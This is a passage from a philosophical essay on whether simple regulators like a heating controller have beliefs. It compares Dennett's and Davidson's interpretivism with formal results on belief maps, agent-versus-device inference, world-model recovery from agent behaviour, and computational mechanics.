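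Dennett calls his position a mild realism, in contrast to the stronger realism of Jerry Fodor, who thinks that beliefs are real only if the pattern in our behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain. To show that a pattern needn't come from a matching one, Dennett produces similar bars by a different method. He scatters black dots around five positions so that they fade gradually into white, then repeatedly picks a small patch at random and gives all its dots the majority colour. Fairly sharp edges appear, although there were none at the start. Our neat attributions of belief might likewise describe something much less neat.

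Richard Rorty holds a weaker view than Dennett's, that the pattern exists only for those who see it. Dennett replies that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

### What is real about a regulator

Virgo and colleagues cite *Real Patterns* to support their claim that the interpretation belongs to the observer, but the patterns that permit it belong to the system. By their lemma, the exact fact about the dynamics that corresponds to an interpretation is that the system never leaves a certain set of joint states once it has entered it. For example, when an observer says that the heating controller believes "exactly 1" in state h and "exactly 2" in state c, the corresponding fact is that if the controller and room are ever in (h, 1) or (c, 2), they will always be in one of those two joint states afterwards.

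This is true whether or not anyone is watching, and it is a real pattern by the test of description length. There are eight joint states, so recording the system's state takes 3 bits per step, or 2,700 bits for 900 steps. If we know that the history begins in (h, 1) or (c, 2), we need only 1 bit per step, plus 8 bits to say which of the eight states belong to the set, for a total of 908 bits. By contrast, the map on which the controller is always totally uncertain corresponds to the set of all eight joint states. Every system stays within the set of all its states, so knowing this saves no bits.

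It is harder to see why this pattern should amount to a belief. A marble rolling around in a deep bowl also never leaves a certain set of positions. The pattern concerns the controller and the room equally, so an observer could also use it to say that the room has beliefs about the controller. And we can describe the history even more briefly, without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the system starts in one of the two states and alternates.

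Dennett cares about whether we can predict a system by asking what it ought to believe and want. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) instead assume that we already know the physical dynamics and ask whether an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals is consistent with those dynamics. They explicitly distinguish this from comparing how well different stances predict. An interpretation that passes their test may be no more useful for prediction than treating a lectern as having beliefs.

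Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs gives a different result even for the heating controller. The controller remembers only its latest reading. A low reading indicates a temperature of 0 or 1 and a high reading a temperature of 2 or 3, so the rule suggests attributing "0 or 1" in state h and "2 or 3" in state c. This attribution is one of the 25 consistent belief maps about the room that don't make the controller's beliefs absurd in both states. It also gives a familiar explanation of the controller's behaviour. The controller heats the room because it thinks the room is cold, and heating will make the room comfortable whether the temperature is 0 or 1.

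If only 1 and 2 count as comfortable, though, the theorem cannot produce this interpretation. It requires a regulator always to believe that its goal is already satisfied, but a controller that believes "0 or 1" thinks the room might be too cold. So the theorem instead attributes the belief "exactly 1", which the controller could not have learned from its latest reading. This interpretation is consistent, but it isn't the one we would reach by taking the intentional stance.

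Staying within a set can involve much more than this. For the detective, a suitable regulating set includes histories in which the cook is guilty and histories in which the gardener is. Staying within it means never charging an innocent person in any of these histories, although she may find different clues in each. Like the stockbroker's order, this pattern holds across many different sequences of events. An interpretivist could reasonably say that the detective has beliefs and the marble doesn't, because far more has to go right for her to stay within her set.

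Dennett describes how a thermostat could come closer to having beliefs. A simple thermostat's states are barely about temperature, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do without modification. Eventually its states have only one interpretation in practice, though others are always possible in principle.

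He compares this to breaking a code. Our spy's ciphertext fitted any message of the right length because her random key was as long as the message. If she had reused a short key, a long ciphertext would very probably have had only one sensible decipherment. On this view, rival interpretations of the heating controller are easy to find because it does so little. This can't be the full explanation, however, because adding complexity never removes the map on which a system is totally uncertain, even when the system is the detective. That is a bad interpretation of her, but we need a stricter standard than consistency to say why.

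### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson also linked belief to interpretation, but he started from language. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator, a task he called "radical interpretation". He was developing an idea of his teacher W. V. Quine, who had argued that such an investigation would never identify a single correct translation.

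Suppose a visitor to an island notices that a woman says "talu" whenever it starts to rain. If "talu" means "it is raining", she believes that it is raining. But it could mean "the sun is shining", in which case she is wrong each time she says it. The visitor can't work out what the word means without knowing what the woman believes, or what she believes without knowing what the word means. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson escapes this circle by holding one factor steady while studying the other. The visitor assumes that the woman is mostly right, and works out what her words mean from there.

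This assumption is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Coherence requires the visitor to find a reasonable degree of logic in what the woman thinks. Correspondence requires the visitor to assume she is responding to much the same features of the world as the visitor would in her place. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson ultimately concluded that our most basic beliefs are about the objects and events that cause them.

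Amoretti and colleagues stress that Davidson considers charity a constitutive part of interpretation and not, as the word suggests, an optional kindness. If the visitor treated everything the woman said as false and confused, the visitor would have no reason to think that she was saying anything. Davidson therefore holds that a creature we could not find largely right and largely coherent would not have beliefs at all, which is a stronger claim than that charity is a useful assumption about people.

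Charity rules out the crossed-wires interpretation of the heating controller, because that interpretation gives the controller false beliefs about what its own signals do. But it doesn't rule out the other interpretations, because systems like this meet the requirements of truth and coherence too easily. While the controller and the room stay in the regulating set, every belief read off that set is true by definition. The brick interpreted as totally uncertain meets the requirements even more easily, since it is never assigned a false belief about the stock market or a contradiction. Charity is demanding in Davidson's own example because the visitor needs a single theory that makes most of a large number of sentences come out true, but an interpreter of a system with two states and no language has very little to make sense of.

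### Are rival interpretations like Fahrenheit and Celsius?

Davidson accepts that more than one interpretation of a speaker may satisfy all these requirements, and that nothing then makes one correct and the others wrong. He doesn't think this makes beliefs any less real. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he points out that air can be at 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius without contradiction, and that this doesn't show that temperature is unreal. Just as we can use different sets of numbers to capture the same relations among temperatures, we can use different sets of our own sentences to capture the same thoughts.

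If this comparison holds for the heating controller, its many belief maps are harmless, because they all describe the same state of mind in different terms. This is easy to test. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related by the formula

F = 1.8 × C + 32,

which converts any reading on one scale to a reading on the other without losing anything. If one room is warmer than another in Celsius, it is also warmer in Fahrenheit, and if one difference in temperature is twice another in Celsius, the same is true in Fahrenheit.

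If temperatures 0, 1 and 2 are all acceptable, then on the smallest regulating set the controller believes "exactly 1" in state h and "exactly 2" in state c. On the largest, it believes "0 or 1" in h and "0, 1 or 2" in c. A dictionary that replaced "exactly 1" with "0 or 1", and "exactly 2" with "0, 1 or 2", would not preserve the logical relations between the beliefs, because "exactly 1" contradicts "exactly 2", whereas "0 or 1" implies "0, 1 or 2". So, unlike two temperature scales, the two interpretations differ over what happens when the controller moves from h to c. On the first it changes its mind, and on the second it only becomes less sure.

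The two interpretations also differ on whether the controller is certain of the temperature. Virgo and colleagues define certainty and complete uncertainty in terms of the attributed set, so they treat it as a full account of what the agent has and hasn't ruled out. On that reading, the controller in h has ruled out 0 under one interpretation and hasn't under the other. A defender of the comparison could say that the two are compatible because the vaguer one is just less complete, since anyone who believes "exactly 1" also believes "0 or 1", but that conflicts with treating the set as a full account.

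The machine that counts heads and tails is an even worse fit. After 7 heads and 3 tails it is in state (8, 4), and after 4 heads and no tails it is in state (5, 1). If it is deciding between biases of 0.6 and 0.4, these states represent the same opinion, because heads are ahead by four in both. If it is estimating the bias, they represent different opinions, with means of about 0.667 and 0.833. We can therefore convert the estimator's opinions into those of the reasoner deciding between two biases, but not the other way round.

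Some rival interpretations do convert perfectly into each other. An observer can say that the controller believes "cold" in h and "warm" in c, or that it believes a water tank is low in h and high in c. The beliefs on the two interpretations correspond one to one and have the same logical relations. But one interpretation is about a room and the other is about a tank, whereas Fahrenheit and Celsius both measure temperature. So even a perfect conversion does not show that two interpretations attribute the same beliefs.

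Davidson was thinking of people who speak. When two interpreters disagree about what a speaker believes, they can often compensate by also disagreeing about what her words mean, and their theories as wholes may then amount to the same thing. The comparison with temperature could be right about some of those cases. The controller has no words, so its interpreters cannot compensate for their disagreement in this way.

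### When two interpretations tie

Dennett agrees that the comparison is flawed, but he doesn't conclude that one of the rivals must be correct. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the simple pattern of bars and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but his pattern takes much more work to calculate. Brown may feel that his pattern is the real one, but Jones can answer that he is getting just as rich because his simpler method lets him place more bets.

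Suppose Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes their predictions differ, occasionally about something very serious. Brown might predict that she will kill herself, for example, and Jones that she won't. Each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve. Even if Brown is right that Ella will kill herself, Jones can count his own prediction as one of the errors he always expected to make, as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner.

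Dennett accepts that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes Ella's real beliefs. The choice would be up to the observer, who could make it on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". But he adds that an interpretation can still be plainly wrong. Someone who can defend an interpretation only by saying that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil should give it up.

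This view looks a lot like conventionalism. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 summary of what he saw as an emerging consensus among interpretivists: "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of beliefs is indispensable in practice. A critic could say that the later talk of real patterns only makes this sound less drastic, because constellations are conventional even though they are useful and constrained by the positions of the stars.

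Ludwig raises a related objection to Davidson. If the idea of belief were just a theoretical tool for making sense of behaviour, there might be no further question about which of two theories is correct when both fit all the behaviour equally well. But we also apply the idea to ourselves, without observing our own behaviour. Ella can tell whether she expects rain without watching herself. This suggests that when two incompatible theories fit the evidence equally well, there is still a real question about which is correct.

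An interpretivist could reply that Ella's statements about her own beliefs are just more behaviour that a good interpretation has to fit. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If Jones and Brown still do equally well once her statements are taken into account, one of them must treat some of her sincere statements about herself as noise, and it is strange to suppose that convenience is the only possible reason not to.

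The charge of conventionalism seems to me only partly right. Conventionalism is the view that no attribution of belief is ever more correct than its rivals, and Dennett holds this only for cases where the best interpretations are equally good. If one interpretation of a system is clearly better than all the others, then on his view it is correct. He expected radically different interpretations of equal merit to be negligible in practice for human beings, and he insisted that there are objective facts about when and why the question of what a system believes has no answer.

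How much he concedes therefore depends on how common ties are. They are very common for the heating controller, and harder to break than Ella's. Jones and Brown can tie only because both make mistakes, whereas the controller's belief maps all fit its dynamics perfectly, so no record of successes and failures could separate them. An interpretivist who accepted consistency as the only standard would have to be a conventionalist about the controller and anything else with more than one consistent belief map.

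### Interpretability as evidence

We could also agree that interpretability matters to belief without agreeing that belief consists in it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, draws this distinction for agency. He reads Dennett as saying that being an agent just means being a system we can explain well by treating it as one, and he thinks many people will find this too dependent on the interpreter. He prefers to treat the success of such explanations as an indicator that the system really is an agent, in the way that a driving licence indicates that its owner can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

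The two views differ on the story of Sherlock Holmes's injury. Interpretivists have to reject it, but if interpretability is only evidence, the story is possible and the evidence is misleading. The views also differ on Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous list. And when two interpretations tie, on the evidential view one of them may be correct even though we can't tell which, as with the two suspects who fit all the evidence.

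Treating interpretability as evidence of beliefs is closer to how we normally think about other people, but it leaves more to explain. List compares inferring agency to inferring that gravity exists from the success of physical explanations that assume it. Physicists can say a good deal about gravity besides the fact that those explanations succeed. Someone who says that beliefs are what make us interpretable should likewise be able to say what beliefs are, which is the question interpretivism was meant to answer.

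For regulators, it matters less than one might expect whether being interpretable is evidence of having beliefs or is what having beliefs consists in. Every system has at least one consistent belief map, and every good regulator, even a doorstop, has one that implies its goal is satisfied. Having such a map is therefore no evidence that a regulator has beliefs, because evidence for a belief has to be more likely when the belief is present than when it is absent. And if having such a map were what having beliefs consisted in, a doorstop would have beliefs. On either view, being interpretable has to involve more than the theorem requires, and Dennett had successful prediction in mind.

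## Requiring the interpretation to predict

If a weather forecaster expects rain, we can learn something about the weather from her forecast, and we can also predict that she will probably carry an umbrella. So when we ask for a predictive interpretation of a regulator, we could want the attributed beliefs to predict the world, or we could want the attribution to help us predict the regulator. Dennett wants help in predicting the system, and beliefs can provide that whether they are true or false. If a man wrongly believes that the trains are on strike, we can predict that he will walk to work.

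### Accurate beliefs and useful attributions

The beliefs we attribute to a machine can predict the world even when we cannot test whether they help us predict the machine, as with the machine that counts heads and tails. On each interpretation, the counter's state implies a probability for the next flip, which we can compare with the result. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we score each forecast by log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the actual result and lower scores are better. If we interpret the counter as estimating the coin's bias, its average score approaches 0.88 bits per flip, the best possible. If we interpret it as choosing between biases of 0.6 and 0.4, it settles on 0.6 and its average score approaches about 0.91. But neither interpretation can help us predict what the counter does, because it has no outputs and anyone who sees the flips can work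 out its totals by counting.

We should not choose an interpretation by its score alone. A third interpretation, on which the counter has been certain all along that the bias is 0.7, scores even better at the start. It is consistent, because a reasoner who is already certain of the bias learns nothing from the flips. Its forecasts are as good as possible from the first flip, but they do not depend on the totals, so we could attribute the same knowledge to a brick. The accuracy comes entirely from an observer who knew about the coin. A rule that always preferred the most accurate beliefs would also prevent us from ever attributing a mistake.

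The good regulator theorem does not guarantee that attributed beliefs predict anything. Beliefs read off a regulating set are true while the agent and environment stay in the set, but they may be too vague to yield a forecast. When temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 are all acceptable, the heating controller has five regulating sets. On the smallest, the controller in state h believes "exactly 1", so it expects a high reading after heating. On the other four, it believes "0 or 1" in h, so either reading is possible. In state c, all five lead it to expect a low reading. To get a forecast at every step, we would have to choose the smallest set. But "exactly 1" is more than the controller could have learned from its sensor, so this choice again gives the controller credit for knowledge that the observer supplied.

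The theorem also does not guarantee that the attribution helps an observer. To find a regulating set, she generally needs to know how both the controller and the room work. With that knowledge and the present joint state, she can already work out everything that will happen. The belief map might still be useful if she knew less. For example, if she could see only the controller but knew that the pair was in the smallest regulating set, she could infer from state h that the temperature was 1. But she would be using the controller as a thermometer rather than predicting what a rational agent would do.

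An example from Biehl and Virgo shows how different their consistency test is from Dennett's comparison of stances. They describe a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1. Fixed formulas determine how the number changes with each input, and the machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise. They show that an observer can interpret the number as the probability that a hidden object is in the first of two states. On this interpretation, the machine updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires and always takes the action that maximises its expected long-run reward.

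This interpretation passes the consistency test perfectly, but it is a slow way to predict the machine. We would have to solve a planning problem to find the best action for each belief, and the solution would include the 0.1188 threshold we already had, because Biehl and Virgo built the machine from a known solution to that problem. Biehl and Virgo also point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences a hidden world, through "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

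### Agents and devices

An early attempt to make Dennett's comparison exact came from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and they compare two kinds of hypothesis about it. A device hypothesis directly specifies how the system responds to its inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and says that the system usually takes the best action for achieving it. They give the two kinds equal prior probability, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour, is

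P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses give to the observed behaviour, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, and D is the same average for the device hypotheses.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A simple device's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ such devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. Both can make mistakes at some unknown rate.

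The experimenters chose the triangle's moves and calculated how surprising each route was under the two kinds of hypothesis. The table gives this surprise as the natural logarithm of one over the probability, so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
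| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

Most of these verdicts match what people would probably say. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 900 to 1. The inefficient route to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there. For the random moves, the test gives a 92% probability of a device. Neither kind of hypothesis explains those moves well, but the test has no option for "neither".

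For the route with a change of target, the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer allows. The figure of 30.3 comes from agents that can switch goals. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the figure is 92.1, and a device becomes the better explanation. The same moves therefore favour an agent by roughly 700 trillion to 1 if agents can switch goals, and a device by roughly a trillion to 1 if they can't.

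The experiments also provide little evidence about beliefs. The general framework allows for agents that are uncertain about their surroundings and learn about them, but every agent in the experiments already knows the grid. The test can therefore identify which balloon the triangle seems to want, but it does not compare different beliefs about where the balloons are.

Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger classes of hypotheses, including every device that a computer program could describe. A standard weighting gives a program of ℓ bits a prior of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. But a program that takes a goal and plans how to achieve it is also a device, so adding this program to any description of an agent turns it into a description of a device. Because the planning program has a fixed length, there is a limit to how far the evidence can favour an agent, however long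 we watch.

One way to weaken this limit is to penalise devices for computing time as well as length. Orseau and colleagues warn that this could make everything look like an agent, because agent hypotheses aren't penalised for the time their planning takes. They suggest compensating by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). This is reasonable, but it means the observer is adjusting the weights to avoid verdicts that seem wrong. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this sort of dependence, describing their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

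McGregor and colleagues later proved that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of belief and goal, which makes these choices even more important. Running in circles counts against the triangle being an agent only because it isn't one of the four goals. McGregor and colleagues say that their result poses a challenge for the Bayesian approach. That seems right, but the result doesn't refute the approach, because Bayes' rule also uses prior weights. A goal that amounts to a list of the system's moves takes about as long to describe as the moves themselves, so it would have no advantage over a device that simply makes those moves. The test can still separate agents from devices, but only with assumptions about which goals and beliefs are plausible.

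### The predictor with unlimited resources

Dennett's clever Martians could predict people by tracking their particles. Suppose a predictor with unlimited computing power could do this for every system. If a system has beliefs only when attributing them improves prediction, nothing would have beliefs relative to this predictor. Whether a woman expects rain would then seem to depend on who was trying to predict her.

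Dennett replies, as with the stockbroker's order, that such a predictor would miss a generalisation. To predict whether the stockbroker will buy the shares, it would have to know which of countless arrangements of particles count as a purchase.

This is a good reply, but it changes what makes beliefs real. The Martians don't need the generalisation to predict anything about particles, so its reality can't depend on their needing it. Dennett can instead use his test of description length, which a pattern can pass whether or not anyone needs the shorter description. However, a complete physical description can already be very short. Someone who knows the rule and the starting grid in the Game of Life doesn't need to be told that the grid will play chess, and knowing it mainly saves her time. We therefore have to count computing time to show that beliefs and goals give us an advantage over a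 complete physical description, and that advantage then depends on how much time the predictor has.

In some ways this relativity is harmless. Once we fix a time limit, there is a fact about which method of prediction works best within it, and predictors can be wrong about that fact. The regress of observers does not return either, because the predictor could be a computer program with no beliefs of its own. We could even avoid choosing a time limit by recording how much the intentional stance helps at every limit. The stance would not help anyone predict the heating controller if they could look things up in a table of eight rows, but it would presumably help a great deal in predicting a person, even with the fastest computer anyone could build. This difference between the person and the controller is real and does not depend on who is observing them.

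The relativity causes more trouble if different time limits favour different beliefs. Suppose Jones's quick interpretation of Ella works better under a tight time limit, and Brown's slower but more accurate one works better under a generous limit. We would then have to say that Ella intends to kill herself relative to one limit and not relative to the other. People are used to speeds being relative, but it is hard to accept that Ella's intentions are. We could say that the interpretation with fewer mistakes is always the right one, but if we keep extending the time limit, we eventually get back to the predictor who doesn't need to attribute beliefs at all.

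### Recovering a model from success

We could instead ask what an agent's behaviour must contain for it to succeed as often as it does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at achieving a wide enough range of goals, we can work out from its behaviour how its environment responds to its actions.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which state it is in. The agent has at least two possible actions, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Every state can be reached from every other. Someone gives the agent a goal, and this goal and what has happened so far completely determine the agent's action.

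The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complicated goals combine these into sequences or offer the agent a choice of sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of parts in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has coherent preferences or any particular internal workings.

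Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3. An investigator who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can push the door first and succeed if the door opens at most k times in its next ten pushes, or it can wait first and succeed if the door opens more than k times in ten. Its first action commits it to one of these options. The investigator repeats this with different values of k to see when the robot changes its choice.

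| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | wait |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | wait |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | wait |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

A perfect robot would switch from waiting to pushing at k = 3, so the investigator would estimate the probability as 3/10. If she could rely on the robot only to achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, it might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and her estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4. By doing the same for every state and action, she could build a model of the whole environment.

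Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p is the true probability. Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each push adds two parts to the sequence and the robot's first action adds one. For the robot with half the best chance of success, the maximum error is about 0.2 with ten pushes and 0.02 with a thousand. Even a robot with only a tenth of the best chance would reveal the probability to within 0.05 if this were true for goals involving a thousand pushes.

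Rare events are harder to recover. If a push opened the door only once in a thousand attempts, a perfect robot would bet on "at most k" for every k in the ten-push version. It would make the same bets if the door could never open, so the investigator could not use its choices to distinguish the two cases.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience, and those with more experience could achieve deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked because they did well enough on average.

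The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, we can infer nothing about the size of the probabilities from its behaviour. Roughly, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The theorem also doesn't cover the heating controller, which cannot be given different goals, or the detective, because the proof requires the agent to observe everything and she cannot see who is guilty.

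A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), removes some of these restrictions and shows that the agent doesn't need to be as versatile. In the original proof, every order in which the door might open counts as a separate sequence, so a goal with ten pushes includes 1,024 sequences. The newer proof uses only goals made up of two subgoals.

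### What the observer still has to supply

This result assumes that the investigator already knows the agent's goals, so it doesn't solve the problem of inferring beliefs and goals together. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning, which works out a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a goal from a policy and a model. Theirs works out a model from a policy and its goals. It needs a range of goals because a single goal rarely reveals enough about the model. If a man wants to stay dry, his taking an umbrella shows only that he thinks rain is likely enough to be worth the trouble. To find out how likely he thinks it is, we would have to see how he behaves when the stakes are different.

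Savage's theorem also recovers probabilities from choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities need not reflect anything the agent has learned. One might be able to fit probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Their procedure avoids this by requiring the agent to succeed in its real environment. But the model it recovers is therefore always approximately true, whereas beliefs can be badly wrong. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. It doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows.

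They also describe a version that is closer to belief. They assume that the agent does well according to its own model, which may be false, rather than in the real environment. The procedure then recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. So if a robot's choices are nearly optimal according to two different models, the two must give similar probabilities. This is a big improvement on the coin-counting machine, whose rival interpretations disagree however many flips it counts. But this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model and acts on it, so we can use it to find out what the agent believes only if we already accept that the agent believes something.

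The observer also has to choose the model's variables. Suppose she swaps the words "open" and "shut" in her description of the door and in her translation of the robot's instructions. The robot will be exactly as successful as before, but she will now say that its push shuts the door with probability 0.3. The procedure won't reveal that she has the words the wrong way round. Even with the right variables, the recovered model generally doesn't show which of two variables affects the other if both change at the same time, as Richens and colleagues note.

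The translation of the instructions matters even more. Imagine a much simpler robot with two buttons. One makes it start by pushing the door and the other makes it start by waiting, and either way it then keeps pushing. An observer who knows that the door opens three times in ten could translate every goal with k below 3 as "press the wait button" and every other goal as "press the push button". The robot would then be perfect at all the goals about the door, and the procedure would recover a probability of about 0.3 from it. But all of that knowledge would have come from the observer's translation.

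Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods that look for models in a neural network's internal activity, where it can be unclear whether a model is in the network, in the tool used to read it, or in both. There is a reasonable answer for a robot that follows ordinary instructions. Its instructions have to keep the same meanings across many tasks, and people can fix those meanings before they know how any door behaves, so the observer can't adjust the translation to make the robot look knowledgeable.

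For agents like this, the observer has much less choice than she had with the heating controller. She still chooses the variables and needs to know what the instructions mean, but she can't choose the probabilities. Suppose a robot does nearly as well as possible, by its own model, at goals involving a thousand pushes. If its choices indicate that it believes a push opens the door 30% of the time, and she says it believes 60%, she is wrong.

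## Requiring the interpretation to be minimal

A robot that can pursue many goals reveals a good deal about its model of the world, but the heating controller cannot pursue many goals, and many interpretations of it predict its behavior equally well. In such cases, people usually prefer the simplest explanation. An observer who applies this rule to a regulator has to say what should be simple. It could be the regulator itself, the world she interprets it as believing in, or her whole account of its beliefs, its goals and how rationally it acts on them.

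Conant and Ashby simplified the regulator by ruling out regulators that choose at random between equally good actions. The heating controller meets this condition because it never acts at random. But the condition concerns only what the controller does, which is the same under every rival account of its beliefs. To choose between those accounts, we would have to simplify something other than the regulator.

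### The smallest world the controller could believe in

The simplest world the controller could believe in has one state. To describe such a world, we only need to say which reading follows each action. With two actions and two readings, there are four such worlds. In one, heating always gives "high" and cooling always gives "low". In another, the readings are reversed.

For any of the four, an observer can say that in both h and c the controller believes the world is in its only state. This is always consistent, because a reasoner has no other state to consider possible. So if we ask only for a consistent interpretation with the smallest model, we may get a controller whose every reading contradicts what it believes. By Virgo and colleagues' definitions, the controller is also both certain and completely uncertain about the state of this world, because the set of states it considers possible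 has only one member but includes every state.

Suppose we also require the model to predict the readings while the controller and room alternate between (h, 1) and (c, 2). The controller heats at 1 and gets a high reading, then cools at 2 and gets a low one. These readings fit only the world in which heating gives "high" and cooling gives "low". A model of that world predicts every reading, but the interpretation is as trivial as the doorstop's, because the controller's belief about the state of the world never changes. We also can't state the controller's goal in these terms, since a world with one state can't be too cold at one time and comfortable at another.

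The same requirement rules out a more natural interpretation, in which the controller believes "cold" in h and "warm" in c. In that two-state world, heating gives a high reading and cooling a low one whether the room is cold or warm, so a minimal model would have only one state.

The one-state world makes a wrong prediction if the controller starts in h at temperature 0. The controller heats the room to 1 and gets a low reading, but the model predicts a high one. From six of the eight joint states, the one-state world makes exactly one wrong prediction and is right from then on. It makes no mistakes from the other two, (h, 1) and (c, 2).

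We could instead require a model that predicts the readings for every sequence of actions from every starting temperature, including sequences this controller would never perform. We can try a few short sequences to see how many states this takes.

| Starting temperature | Heat | Cool | Cool, then heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | low | low, low |
| 1 | high | low | low, low |
| 2 | high | low | low, high |
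| 3 | high | high | high, high |

No two rows are the same, so the model needs at least four states. The usual check for minimality is whether all of a model's states make different predictions. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) describes this check for models with probabilities. The real room passes it. Any other four-state model that gets every prediction right must have one state for each temperature, with the same readings and the same changes of state, so it can differ from the room only in the names of its states.

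This uniqueness result rules out both the one-state world and the world with only "cold" and "warm". But a water tank with four levels is the room with its states renamed, so the result does not determine whether the controller's beliefs are about temperature or water.

Minimising the model also doesn't settle what the controller believes, because all 25 belief maps that don't make its beliefs absurd in both states use the same four-state model. We could minimise the belief map too, but the two obvious ways to do so give opposite answers. Minimising the number of possibilities in each belief gives "exactly 1" in h and "exactly 2" in c. Minimising the differences between the beliefs in h and c gives the map on which the controller is totally uncertain in both, since that is the only one of the 25 that attributes the same belief to both states.

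### Grouping histories by what they predict

The result for the room has a general counterpart in computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and use information about their past. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) considers a process that produces a sequence of observations whose statistics don't change over time. It groups two histories together if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other, and calls these groups causal states.

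The idea also works for processes with inputs, such as the room. If someone heats the room and gets a low reading, the temperature must now be exactly 1. If she then heats it again, gets a high reading, cools it and gets a low one, the temperature is back at exactly 1. The longer history doesn't help her predict what will happen next any better than the shorter one, so the two histories belong together.

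Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no grouping of histories predicts better than the causal states, because a causal state keeps everything in the history that bears on the future. A grouping that combined histories from two causal states would blend their different forecasts and be less accurate on average. An equally accurate rival can therefore only split the causal states into smaller groups, which means storing details of the past that don't improve the forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory a grouping requires by the entropy of its groups, the same measure that Conant and Ashby applied to a regulator's outcomes. The causal states have the lowest entropy of any grouping that predicts as well as possible, and any such grouping with the same entropy is the same grouping with different labels. The only exceptions involve histories with probability zero.

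Shalizi and Crutchfield say this answer depends on a prior choice. To use Occam's razor, the principle that we should do no more than a job requires, we have to say what the job is and what counts as more or less. The job they choose is predicting the whole future. Someone who cared only about the next reading could treat temperatures 1 and 2 as the same, because telling them apart takes two actions.

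They also assume, among other things, that time comes in steps and that the statistics never change. The second assumption has a large effect for the heating controller. A process that has always been running with unchanging statistics is already alternating between (h, 1) and (c, 2), so the starting points that expose the one-state world's mistakes have probability zero. The length of a time step also matters. An observer who looked only at every second step would always find the controller in the same state and the room at the same temperature, and would need no memory to predict them.

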